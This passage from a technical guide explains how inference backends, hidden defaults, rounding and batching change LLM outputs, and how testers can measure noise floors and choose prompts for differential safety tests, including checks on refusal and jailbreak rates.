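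Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. If a token has already appeared and its logit is positive, the program usually divides the logit by the penalty. Suppose the model needs to write "12" again in a calculation, and "12" has a logit of 20 while "13" has 19. With a penalty of 1.1, the logit for "12" falls to about 18.2 and the model writes "13". The drop of 1.8 is more than a hundred times the distance between neighbouring FP16 numbers of this size. The penalty can change the output even under greedy decoding, because the program applies it before picking the highest logit.

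Without Ollama, and with LMDeploy's extra token removed, the scores range from 78.24 to 78.47. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 16.60 points to about 0.23, or three problems out of 1,319.

Ollama's gap is harder to account for exactly, because Pape and colleagues removed its extra token and its penalty only in separate tests. The two improvements add up to 19.02 points, more than the whole gap, so they must overlap if Ollama with both corrections would score about the same as the other stacks. One hint that it would is that Ollama with the extra token but no penalty scored 73.54, exactly what LMDeploy scored under the same conditions. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding both improvements to Ollama's score gives 84.31, very close to the 84.23 of transformers. Testing both corrections together would show whether Ollama matches the other stacks.

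Pape and colleagues say that they held the "decoding parameters" constant, but they did so only for the settings they sent. Ollama added a penalty that the others didn't, and two of the programs gave the model a different prompt. The 16.60 points therefore measure what can happen when someone installs these programs and trusts their defaults. That is useful to know because many people do this, but we can learn very little about rounding from it. Pape and colleagues report the hidden defaults openly and describe them as correctable, though their abstract attributes the 16.6 points to "the choice of backend alone".

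The hidden defaults also weaken some of the paper's further tests. The gap persisted on a different chip and with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, which the paper takes as evidence of a general software effect. But an extra token or a penalty would lower the scores on any chip and at any temperature. The test with four requests at a time had to leave out Ollama and llama.cpp. In that test, the gap for the DeepSeek model was 4.55 points, but nearly all of it came from LMDeploy, and the other three programs were within 0.24 points of one another. The same caution applies to the finding that the success rate of jailbreaks on this model varied by 8.9 points between programs.

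### What remains after the corrections

The 0.23 points don't measure how similar the answers are, since different answers can produce equal scores, as happened with the dog-breed network that CRADLE tested. Pape and colleagues turned off SGLang's CUDA graphs, which save time by recording a series of chip operations and replaying it. The DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K stayed at 78.24, but some individual answers changed. A refusal rate could likewise stay the same while decisions on individual prompts changed.

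Larger differences also remain on harder questions. On GPQA, with Ollama left out, the DeepSeek model's scores ranged from 31.31% to 35.86%, a gap of nine questions out of 198. Removing LMDeploy's extra token did not change its GPQA score. Making LMDeploy break ties the way PyTorch does reduced the gap to five questions.

Prefix caching (reusing the key-value cache between prompts that begin alike) also had some effect, because it changes how the program divides up the calculation and therefore how it rounds. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by seven questions on Ollama and lowered it by one on llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no numerical feature that always raised or lowered the scores. They also compared the models' internal values layer by layer and found small differences that built up, with no single layer causing the problem.

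These results suggest checking hidden settings and input tokens before investigating kernels. A hidden setting can change a score by ten points, while the numerical features that Pape and colleagues tested changed it by at most 3.54. A tester who starts with kernels may spend weeks on a difference caused by one extra token.

### How much of the variation comes from the serving program

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, tried to put a figure on the serving program's share of the variation in benchmark scores. They ran three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on six benchmarks in five ways: with transformers directly, with Hugging Face's pipeline wrapper, with LangChain (a toolkit for building applications, here wrapped around the pipeline), with vLLM and with Ollama. For each model and benchmark,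 they calculated the variance of the five scores:

σ² = (1/5) Σ (s_b − s̄)²

Here s_b is the score with program b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s̄ is the average of the five scores. They averaged σ² over all the models and benchmarks and got 0.00074 with greedy decoding and 0.00190 with each program's default settings. They describe the ratio of the first figure to the second, 39%, as the serving program's share. They attribute the rest to random sampling and differences in default settings, and warn that this split is only approximate.

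The 39% includes differences that don't come from arithmetic. LangChain used the same engine and weights as transformers, yet its scores for Llama 3.2 1B differed by 0.049 on average, about five points out of a hundred. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to how LangChain handles prompts. The total of 0.00190 also depends heavily on odd default output limits. vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. A safety tester who kept these defaults would see only the first 16 tokens of each vLLM reply, so they could see an apology but not a set of instructions.

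With greedy decoding, vLLM's scores almost exactly matched those of transformers for Llama and Gemma, but differed by 0.025 on average for Qwen2.5. Masoudian and colleagues attribute the Qwen2.5 difference to vLLM's attention kernel, but this is doubtful because their list of default settings suggests a simpler cause. By default, transformers applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 to Qwen2.5 and vLLM applied none, while neither applied one to Llama or Gemma. The settings listed for the greedy runs omit the penalty, so it may well have stayed at its default.

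Their other results only partly fit this explanation. When they set the penalty to 1.1 in every program, this time with random sampling, Qwen2.5's average difference on factual benchmarks across the programs fell from 0.0168 to 0.0074. But vLLM still differed significantly from transformers in 12 of 33 comparisons across the three models. Repeating the greedy runs with equal penalties would show which explanation is right. The reference can also have hidden settings, since transformers took this penalty from a file released with the model.

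### Requests that never reach the model

In some tests, the serving program can determine the result before the model runs. A model working as an agent uses tools, such as a file search, by writing a tool call in a set format. The tester's software usually sends the list of tools in a separate field of the request. Without using the weights, the serving program has to write this list into the prompt, then find any tool call in the model's reply and convert it into a structured command.

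Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to four programs. Ollama rejected it for the Phi-3 and Gemma 3 models because its entries for them were not marked as supporting tools. llama.cpp accepted it for both models with the same weight files. vLLM rejected it for both models Tang and Zheng tried there until they turned on two options, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

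The rejections were easy to miss because the testing software retried several times, gave up, and saved an error message as if the model had written it. A simple count would give Phi-3 0% for valid tool calls, although the model never ran. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, Phi-3 averaged 38% over eight runs. The sample is too small to estimate Phi-3's performance precisely (the 95% interval runs from 12% to 75%), but it is enough to show that 0% was wrong.

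This kind of error could be serious in a safety evaluation. If a tester wants to know whether a model will use a tool to break into a computer, a rejected request may look like a refusal by the model. The model would then seem safe on Ollama and dangerous on llama.cpp, even though its weights and behaviour were the same on both.

A comparison that uses the same format for every model can still be unfair in some ways. With Ollama's tool field and some extra instructions in the prompt, 82% of Llama 3.2's turns were valid tool calls, compared with 44% when the tools were described only in the prompt. Tang and Zheng recommend a fixed format for comparing models, and a full description of the configuration when testing a model and server together as a product. A tester comparing stacks can do both, first using identical inputs to look for faults, and then using each program's usual settings to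 see what its users get.

### What to fix and record

These cases lead to a list of things a tester should set explicitly and save with the results. Much of it matches what Pape and colleagues recommend researchers report.

| Item | What to do |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Apply it once, outside the serving programs, and save the resulting text |
| Token IDs | Convert the text once and send every stack the same list of integers, if it accepts one |
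| Start-of-text token | Check that the model receives exactly as many as the template calls for |
| Sampling | Set the temperature, sampling limits, seed and every penalty, even where the default looks right |
| Length | Set the same maximum length and stop phrases |
| Weights and precision | Save the exact file, and the number format of the weights, the arithmetic and the key-value cache |
| Caching and batching | Start with prefix caching off and one request at a time |
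| Kernels | Name the attention kernel, and note whether CUDA graphs are on |
| Versions | Save the versions of the serving program, PyTorch, kernel libraries and chip driver, preferably as a container |
| Hardware | Note the chip and how many the program used |
| Tools | Save the tool format, and any option that forces the reply into a format |
| Errors | Count rejected requests, timeouts and empty replies separately from the model's answers |

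The tester should also check what each program processed, because a program can add tokens to those it was sent, as Ollama does. Many programs report the number of prompt tokens. If the tester sent 412 tokens and the program reports 413, it has probably added one. To check for a hidden repetition penalty, the tester can send a prompt with many repeated words and compare the logits. A penalty lowers the positive logits of those words by about the same proportion, which rounding would not do.

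Converting the weights to another file format can also change them slightly. llama.cpp and Ollama use the GGUF format, so they load a different file from the other programs. Masoudian and colleagues count the effects of this conversion as part of using Ollama, because its users can't avoid it. A tester looking for faults in the arithmetic would do better to compare the numbers in the two files first.

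Recording only that caching was on can miss a difference between the stacks. SGLang reuses only complete cache pages, and the page size depends partly on the attention kernel. With 64-token pages, it reuses nothing from a 32-token prompt and only the first 64 tokens of a 65-token prompt. vLLM's default 16-token blocks would let it reuse all 32 tokens at the start of a longer prompt, so the two programs would divide up the same calculation differently.

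### What published papers leave out

Few papers contain enough information to reconstruct such a list. Of the 9,018 papers in Pape and colleagues' survey whose authors ran open-weight models, 6,761 linked to code or a project page, 6,098 of them directly to GitHub. Of those GitHub repositories, 460 no longer contained code or had disappeared, and another 1,778 had no file listing the required software. The remaining 3,860, about 43% of the 9,018 papers, had such a file, though it did not always give exact versions.

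These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the papers. Pape and colleagues manually checked 50 papers at each stage and agreed with 88% of the model's decisions about which papers were relevant, 96% of those about code and 94% of those about the serving program.

The survey probably makes the situation look better than it is for anyone comparing stacks. A reader who sees Ollama 0.13.5 listed in a file knows which program to install, but would have to run that version and look at what it does to find the extra token and the penalty. Pape and colleagues also recommend publishing the score for every question, which would at least let later testers see which answers had changed.

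## Measuring how much outputs vary when nothing is wrong

Even with identical input tokens and settings, two serving stacks can produce different outputs, and so can two runs of the same stack. Before blaming a difference on a fault, the tester needs to know how much outputs vary without one. The tester can measure this with control runs, in which nothing of interest changes. The divergence between these runs is the noise floor. If restarting a server changes 5 refusals in 1,000, a second stack that disagrees with the first on 5 in 1,000 may be working correctly.

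### Three numbers with two sums

The variation starts with rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of addition, as it did for 2,048, 1 and 1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, where the numbers just above 1 go up in steps of about 0.0078:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

The total rounds up if the two small numbers are added to each other first, because their sum is slightly more than half a step. If they are added one at a time, each is less than half a step and is lost to rounding. In the 32-bit format FP32, the steps are about 65,000 times finer, so both orders give the same result for these numbers.

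Longer sums have many more possible orders. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero. A language model adds thousands of numbers to get each value in each layer, and the order depends on several things that users never see.

### What changes the order

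Some GPU kernels add results from the cores as they arrive, in an order that can change between runs, but a language model's forward pass normally uses none of these kernels. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was the same to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same requests in exactly the same batches would therefore repeat its answers. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation that outputs vary because cores finish at unpredictable times, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from their paper to disagree with it.

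Batches change with what other users are sending. If a kernel has 500 sums to do, it can give each core whole sums. If it has only one sum of 100 numbers, giving it to one core would leave the others idle, so the kernel may split the sum into five parts of 20, give each part to a different core, and then add the five subtotals. This method, called a split reduction, saves time but adds the numbers in a different order, so a user can get slightly different logits on a quiet server than on a busy one.

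Prefix caching has a similar effect. An attention kernel might add up the contributions of earlier tokens in blocks of 32, so a prompt of 128 tokens takes four blocks. But if 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the 80 and two for the other 48. Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on a model working as an agent. According to the summary in Blagojevich and Sunderland's *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), reusing the cache made 37.4% of episodes diverge with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with a 4-bit version, while every run without reuse repeated exactly.

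The order can also change when a server restarts. Some programs time several versions of a kernel at startup and keep the fastest, so chance decides between versions that are almost equally fast. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a bug report from September 2026 in which vLLM's greedy output changed between fresh starts for this reason, even with its batch-invariant mode on. Outputs matched bit for bit between starts that selected the same version. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran such a search twice on one GPU for nine matrix sizes, and the selected version changed for one of them. Across three types of GPU, the selection was the same for only three of the nine sizes.

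Different chips can produce different results even when they add the same numbers in the same order. NVIDIA's tensor cores, which do most matrix arithmetic, round intermediate results in ways that vary between generations and that NVIDIA does not document.

### From a rounding error to a different reply

With greedy decoding, none of this affects the reply unless the error is larger than the margin. Cooper and colleagues measured the margin g at each position t, and the shift Δ, which is the change in that margin between GPUs A and B:

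Δ(t) = g_A(t) − g_B(t)

They express both in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A margin of 0.1 nats means the top token is about 1.1 times as likely as the runner-up, and a margin of 4 nats means about 55 times as likely.

Across 2.6 million positions, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, so rounding cannot change a typical token. But about 1% of positions had margins below 0.1 nats, and the median shift between GPUs in BF16 was 0.063 nats. Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. For margins below 0.1 nats, the share of tokens at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the error, so an error ten times smaller puts about a tenth as many tokens at risk.

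In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model given the same prompt in two runs wrote "know" in the first and "have" in the second. In the first run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first gap is 0.125 nats, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next number was enough to close the gap.

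A small risk at each token builds up over a long reply. If each token has a chance p of changing, the chance that a reply of L tokens diverges somewhere is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.1% and L = 1,000, this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

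The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to make the replies diverge, independently of the others. Neither assumption is true, but the formula is still a useful guide. Cooper and colleagues estimated p from their measured margins and shifts, then compared the formula's predictions with the share of problems on which replies diverged. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5.

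Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts. A tester who wants to measure the effect of rounding should therefore compare logits only up to that point, as Cooper and colleagues did.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The 992 must have diverged again later, because the most common reply appeared only 78 times.

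He then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, they use one kernel configuration for every size. For attention, they split the cached tokens into parts of a fixed size instead of fixing the number of parts. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 cached tokens into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and fewer, larger parts on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

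With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the variation. We can't tell from this test what would happen on another type of chip, where the same kernels could round differently.

The new kernels were slower than the standard ones. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

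### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode built on this idea. SGLang's came first, in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a test with prompts of different lengths cut from one long text. In normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt gave up to 18 different outputs. In deterministic mode, all trials of a prompt gave the same output. Deterministic mode made SGLang 34% slower on average with its two faster attention kernels.

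SGLang's developers also had to change how the program divides long prompts, which it processes in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk holds all of the first prompt and the start of the second, so where SGLang cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. The deterministic mode cuts prompts only at multiples of a fixed size, such as 2,048 tokens.

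vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. An earlier version of vLLM's page limited it to NVIDIA's H and B series, but it now also runs on older NVIDIA chips such as the A100, on AMD's Instinct GPUs, and on Intel GPUs. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. When a model runs on several GPUs, the mode also fixes the order in which vLLM adds up their partial results, apart from an exception for a few unusual model sizes.

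The list of tested models doesn't include the Qwen3.5 family. Most layers in Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers, which combine all the earlier tokens into one running summary instead of attending to each one. *Flide* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM's batch-invariant mode can't run these layers, although SGLang's deterministic mode can.

The slowdown is still large. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) reports that, with 32 simultaneous requests, vLLM's deterministic mode produced 55% as many tokens per second as its normal mode. Most public services will probably leave it off for this reason. An evaluation run with the mode on can be repeated exactly, but it records only one of the replies that users of an ordinary server might get.

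These modes can also have bugs. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by the engineer monishver11, describes an automatic test of vLLM that generates a reply twice, once a token at a time and once with a small model drafting several tokens for the main model to check together. With the batch-invariant mode on, the two replies should match, but the test sometimes failed on NVIDIA's L4 chips. A tester who relies on a deterministic mode should first check that it works by sending it the same prompts alone and in batches.

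Within one stack, a deterministic mode is a good way to rule out batching. If a refusal changes with the number of simultaneous requests in normal mode but not in deterministic mode, ordinary rounding is the likely cause. The mode helps much less when comparing two stacks, because each program fixes its own order of addition. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that its developers got identical bits from vLLM and the training program TorchTitan, but only by checking every kernel call and using vLLM's kernels in TorchTitan. Their training run became 2.4 times slower. Doing the same for a differential test would remove the noise, but also the separate code that makes the comparison worthwhile.

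### How to make control runs

Two stacks will rarely match exactly, so the tester has to measure the noise floor, which is how much outputs vary when nothing is wrong. Blagojevich and Sunderland use four kinds of control run, and it makes sense to repeat a run with nothing changed before trying any of them.

| Control run | What the tester changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing: the same server gets the same requests again, one at a time | Whether the set-up repeats itself at all |
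| Restart | Stops the server and starts it again with the same settings | Kernel selection and other choices made at start-up |
| Batch | The number of requests the server processes together | Split reductions and padding |
| Kernel | One kernel, such as the one for attention | The effect of another correct way to do the same calculation |
| Serving program | The program, with 16-bit weights in both | All the ordinary differences between two programs |

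With one request at a time and caching off, repeating a run should normally give identical logits. If it doesn't, the tester should look for a changed input before suspecting the chip. Cooper and colleagues found that the chat template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date in the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, repeated runs had different prompts, and up to 37.6% of replies differed as a result. The differences looked just like hardware noise until they held the date constant.

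The control runs should use the same prompts as the real comparison, because the noise floor depends on the margins. Questions with obvious answers will produce a very low floor, which is a poor guide to the noise on borderline requests. The last control in the table is less reliable than the others because it compares two serving programs, and if either has a bug, treating the result as ordinary noise would hide it.

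### 2,400 decisions on two models

Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the most complete set of controls so far. They tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). Both are decision models, which choose one option from a fixed list instead of writing a reply. For example, they might classify a bank customer's question or decide whether an agent should use a tool.

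Blagojevich and Sunderland used the first 200 questions from each of 12 public datasets, 2,400 in all, and ran the test on one NVIDIA GB10 chip. They ran the models in BF16 with transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, and then in four quantised versions: Q8_0 (8-bit) and Q4_K_M (4-bit) in llama.cpp, and FP8 (8-bit) and NVFP4 (4-bit) in vLLM. The table gives the number of decisions that changed.

| Comparison | Clef-flash (9B) | Clef (27B) |
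|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Batch size from 1 to 8 in transformers | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
| Another kernel in transformers | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| transformers to llama.cpp, BF16 | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| transformers to vLLM, BF16 | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
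| BF16 to Q8_0 in llama.cpp | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| BF16 to FP8 in vLLM | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| BF16 to Q4_K_M in llama.cpp | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| BF16 to NVFP4 in vLLM | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Each control run changed between 0% and 0.92% of decisions. The 8-bit versions changed 0.88% to 2.12% and the 4-bit versions 3.50% to 5.79%, because quantisation alters the weights.

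A result of zero doesn't prove that restarts never change a decision. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which a result of zero would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − p)^2400 = 0.025

This gives p = 0.15%, so the true rate could still be one or two decisions in a thousand.

To compare two rates, Blagojevich and Sunderland drew 2,400 questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. Every 4-bit version changed clearly more decisions than every control run. For the 8-bit versions, this was true in 29 of 32 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved Q8_0. Two of them compared it with restarts of NVFP4 in vLLM, which aren't a very relevant control because Q8_0 ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the BF16 version changed nothing.

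The version of transformers in this test had three implementations of the Gated DeltaNet layers. It selected one based on which other packages it could import, and didn't report which one it was using. Installing a package for some other purpose could therefore change the kernel without anyone noticing, and alter 10 to 14 decisions out of 2,400.

### The predictions that failed

Before looking at the quantisation results, Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions. Three were right for Clef-flash: the 4-bit versions changed more decisions than any control run, the effect of the kernel change fell within the range seen across vLLM restarts, and llama.cpp in BF16 gave identical results after a restart. The other two were wrong for both Clef-flash and Clef.

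On Clef-flash, switching to FP8 changed 51 decisions and restarting vLLM in BF16 changed none, although FP8 had been expected to change no more than the restart. The effect was clear even compared with restarting FP8 itself, which changed 5. Changing the serving program had been expected to change at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantisation, but on Clef-flash it changed only 6 or 8, compared with 21 for Q8_0 and 51 for FP8. The gap was smaller on Clef, where switching to llama.cpp changed 16 decisions and Q8_0 changed 25, too close for the test to distinguish.

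The second result is encouraging for differential testing because correct programs with the same weights disagreed less than feared. But they still disagreed enough to hide a small fault. On Clef, switching programs changes 13 to 16 decisions even without a bug, so a bug that changed ten would be hard to notice from the count alone.

A third pattern also didn't hold on the second model. On Clef-flash, restarting vLLM changed more decisions as the number of bits fell (0, 5 and then 20), but on Clef it changed 4, 0 and then 22. A tester therefore can't assume that the floor measured for one version of a model holds for another.

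One restart isn't enough either. Blagojevich and Sunderland later started Clef's NVFP4 version a third time. The second and third runs differed on only 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. The first run had compiled its code from scratch and processed longer lists of questions, while the other two had loaded their compiled code from a cache. Blagojevich and Sunderland couldn't tell which of these differences mattered. They think kernel selection by FlashInfer is an unlikely cause, because the later runs loaded the 110 configurations that the first had chosen. A tester who had made only the second and third runs would have put the floor at 4 decisions instead of 22.

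The total effect of quantisation was much steadier. The three NVFP4 runs changed 137, 139 and 137 decisions compared with transformers in BF16. The number of changed decisions was therefore a good measure of the NVFP4 version, but which questions changed in any single run depended partly on chance.

Two simpler measures were misleading. The first was the share of questions with identical logits, because a higher share did not always mean fewer changed decisions. After a restart in BF16, Clef's logits were identical to the last bit on only 6.7% of questions, and 4 decisions changed. After a restart in NVFP4, Clef-flash's logits were identical on 76.8% of questions, but 20 decisions changed. The second was accuracy, because improved and worsened decisions can cancel out. On the full set of 31,275 questions, Clef's Q4_K_M version changed 1,000 decisions but gave only six fewer correct answers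 than the original. Of those decisions, 436 got worse, 430 got better, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another.

An important weakness of the comparison between programs is that vLLM handled 16 requests at a time and llama.cpp only one. vLLM's restart figures therefore include the effects of changing batches, and llama.cpp's perfect record may be due more to the lack of batching than to its code. Both models also have the same design, and all the results come from one type of chip. The figures are best read as an example of what control runs can show, not as a standard noise floor for other stacks.

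### Busy servers

Li and colleagues tested batching more directly by asking four Qwen3.5 models multiple-choice questions on an NVIDIA H200, first with one client sending requests and then with 64 at once. They prevented requests from reusing one another's cached prefixes, so this reuse couldn't explain the differences.

In vLLM, up to 3.2% of the top answers changed, and in SGLang up to 1.7%. The largest changes were in the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. For the 27-billion-parameter model, at most 0.4% changed in vLLM. Li and colleagues were comparing these programs with their own, Flide, in which at most 0.2% changed, so they had an interest in the result. Still, the direction fits what Thinking Machines Lab found, and the worst case is more than three times the largest control result for Clef and Clef-flash. A floor measured on a quiet server could seriously understate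 the variation users see at busy times, especially with a small model.

### Long answers

A decision model makes one choice in one forward pass, so changes are easy to count, but this doesn't directly measure what happens over hundreds of tokens. To test long answers, Yuan and colleagues ran four models in vLLM on all 12 combinations of two GPU types (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The number of GPUs matters because each one calculates part of a sum and the program then adds the parts.

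A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 was tested on a set of mathematics problems. More than 90% of its answers diverged at some point when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the changes didn't affect whether the answer was right, and accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 percentage points across the 12 set-ups.

The results were much less stable on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 harder problems. The standard deviation there was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a variation of up to 9%, which understates the spread, because the best and worst of 12 results with that standard deviation must be at least 17 points apart. Answer length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem.

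Using more GPUs or smaller batches tended to increase the variation in the models' probabilities. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small batches involve more sequential steps in which errors can build up. Another possible reason is that kernels are more likely to split reductions when there is little work to share out.

Chip type may matter more than batching. Cooper and colleagues found that in BF16, the answer text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. When they used a single GPU and varied only the make-up of the batches, the highest figure was about 25%. They also built kernels that fix the order of addition on every type of chip and avoid tensor cores. With these kernels, the text differed between chips on only one problem across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

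These figures can't be compared directly with the 0 to 0.92% for decision models, because a reply counts as divergent if one word changes, while a decision counts only if the chosen option changes. The decision figures are probably the better guide to a short reply whose label depends mainly on one early choice, such as "Sorry" or "First" in the answer to the lock question. They are a poor guide when the model reasons for thousands of tokens before deciding whether to help, because a difference in any of those tokens could change the reasoning that follows.

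Agent tasks combine many such choices. CAISI's test of exploit-writing allowed up to 300 messages. The batch change on Clef-flash flipped 0.33% of choices. At that rate, a 300-message task with one independent choice per message would have about a 63% chance of at least one flip. Some flips would not change the outcome, so only repeated runs of the whole task can show how much the final result varies.

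Even for short replies, the decision figures may understate how often decisions change in a safety test. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that flips were concentrated on questions where the original model was unsure. Safety testers often choose borderline requests, which may well have smaller margins than questions about banking or general knowledge. Testers can use batch-invariant kernels to check how much batching alone changes refusals.

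### A noise floor in nats

Testers can avoid the problem of diverging texts by giving both stacks the same finished text and comparing the probabilities they assign to each token. Lu and Ni did this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one stack gives token v the probability P(v) and the other gives it Q(v), the divergence at that position is:

KL = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

They added this up over each text to get a figure in nats per sequence. If two tokens each have a 50% probability in one stack, but 52.5% and 47.5% in the other, that position contributes about 0.00125 nats.

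Lu and Ni ran Qwen3 8B in vLLM on 256 texts of 768 tokens. They changed the order of addition by selecting other kernels, splitting the model across two or four GPUs, or turning on the batch-invariant mode. Each change produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence, equivalent to about 160 of the small shifts in the example. When they reran the model with the same kernels, the results were identical.

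Batch size hardly mattered in Lu and Ni's test. As long as vLLM used the same saved kernel selection, 99.3% of the token probabilities were the same with 8 simultaneous texts as with 256. This doesn't necessarily contradict Thinking Machines Lab's result, because the two tests gave the chip different kinds of work. Lu and Ni's server was processing finished texts, so even eight of them gave it thousands of tokens to process. A server that is generating replies handles only one new token per request at each step, so its kernels are much more likely to split their sums when there are few requests.

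Lu and Ni conclude that a difference below about 0.2 nats per sequence between two vLLM runs means nothing unless both runs use the same kernel selection. Some quantised models differ from the original by less than that. When they quantised Mistral 7B, the divergence was about 12 nats with 4-bit weights but only 0.13 with one of the 8-bit formats, which they could measure because they calculated it in FP32 outside vLLM. The comparison with the 0.2-nat threshold is rough, because the Mistral measurements used shorter texts and a different model. But it fits the results for Clef, where 4-bit versions stood out clearly and Q8_0 was close to the largest control runs.

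A floor in nats uses information from every token, including those where the top choice stays the same, so a tester can detect a small numerical change with far fewer prompts than by counting flips. But it doesn't show whether any refusal changed. A difference of 0.2 nats could come from tiny shifts at hundreds of safe positions or from a large shift at the one position where the next token is either "Sorry" or "First".

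Calculating the divergence can also introduce errors. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a small Qwen2.5 model with an 8-bit copy, using PyTorch's standard KL divergence function in FP16. The function returned between 0% and 58% of the true divergence, depending on the number of rows in each call, because the average became too small for FP16 to represent. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits reduced this variation to less than 0.5%.

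## Choosing prompts and request patterns that can expose a difference

Once a tester knows how much outputs vary when nothing is wrong, the next job is to choose tests that could reveal something more. Most prompts are of little use for this, because the model's top token is so far ahead that neither rounding nor a small fault changes it. Testers have three main sources of better tests:

| Source | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
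|---|---|---|
| Standard safety prompt sets | Faults that change many answers | Rare flips |
| Prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying | Small changes in the logits | Faults that appear only when requests overlap |
| Patterns of simultaneous requests | Mistakes in batching, caching and scheduling | Faults that affect every request in the same way |

### Standard sets and rare flips

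Many researchers use the same collections of safety prompts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) used harmful instructions from AdvBench, one such collection, along with jailbreak prompts and BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Its controls were questions on general knowledge, science and truthfulness. If a change of stack alters science answers as often as refusals, the change probably has no special effect on refusals.

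A standard prompt set lets the tester compare results with published ones, and it will usually reveal a large fault. Pape and colleagues used one such set, JailbreakBench, to find an 8.9-point difference in jailbreak success between serving programs.

Rare flips are much harder to catch. After checking changed answers by hand, Kadadekar estimated that batching flipped about 0.16% of them. The formula for the divergence of long replies works here too, with p as the chance that a prompt flips and n prompts in place of L tokens. With p = 0.16% and n = 100, the chance of seeing at least one flip is 1 − 0.9984^100, or about 15%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flip, the tester needs:

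n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9984) ≈ 1,870 prompts

| Chance of a flip per prompt | Chance of seeing one in 30 prompts | Chance of seeing one in 100 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 5% | 15% | about 1,870 |
| 0.5% | 14% | 39% | about 600 |
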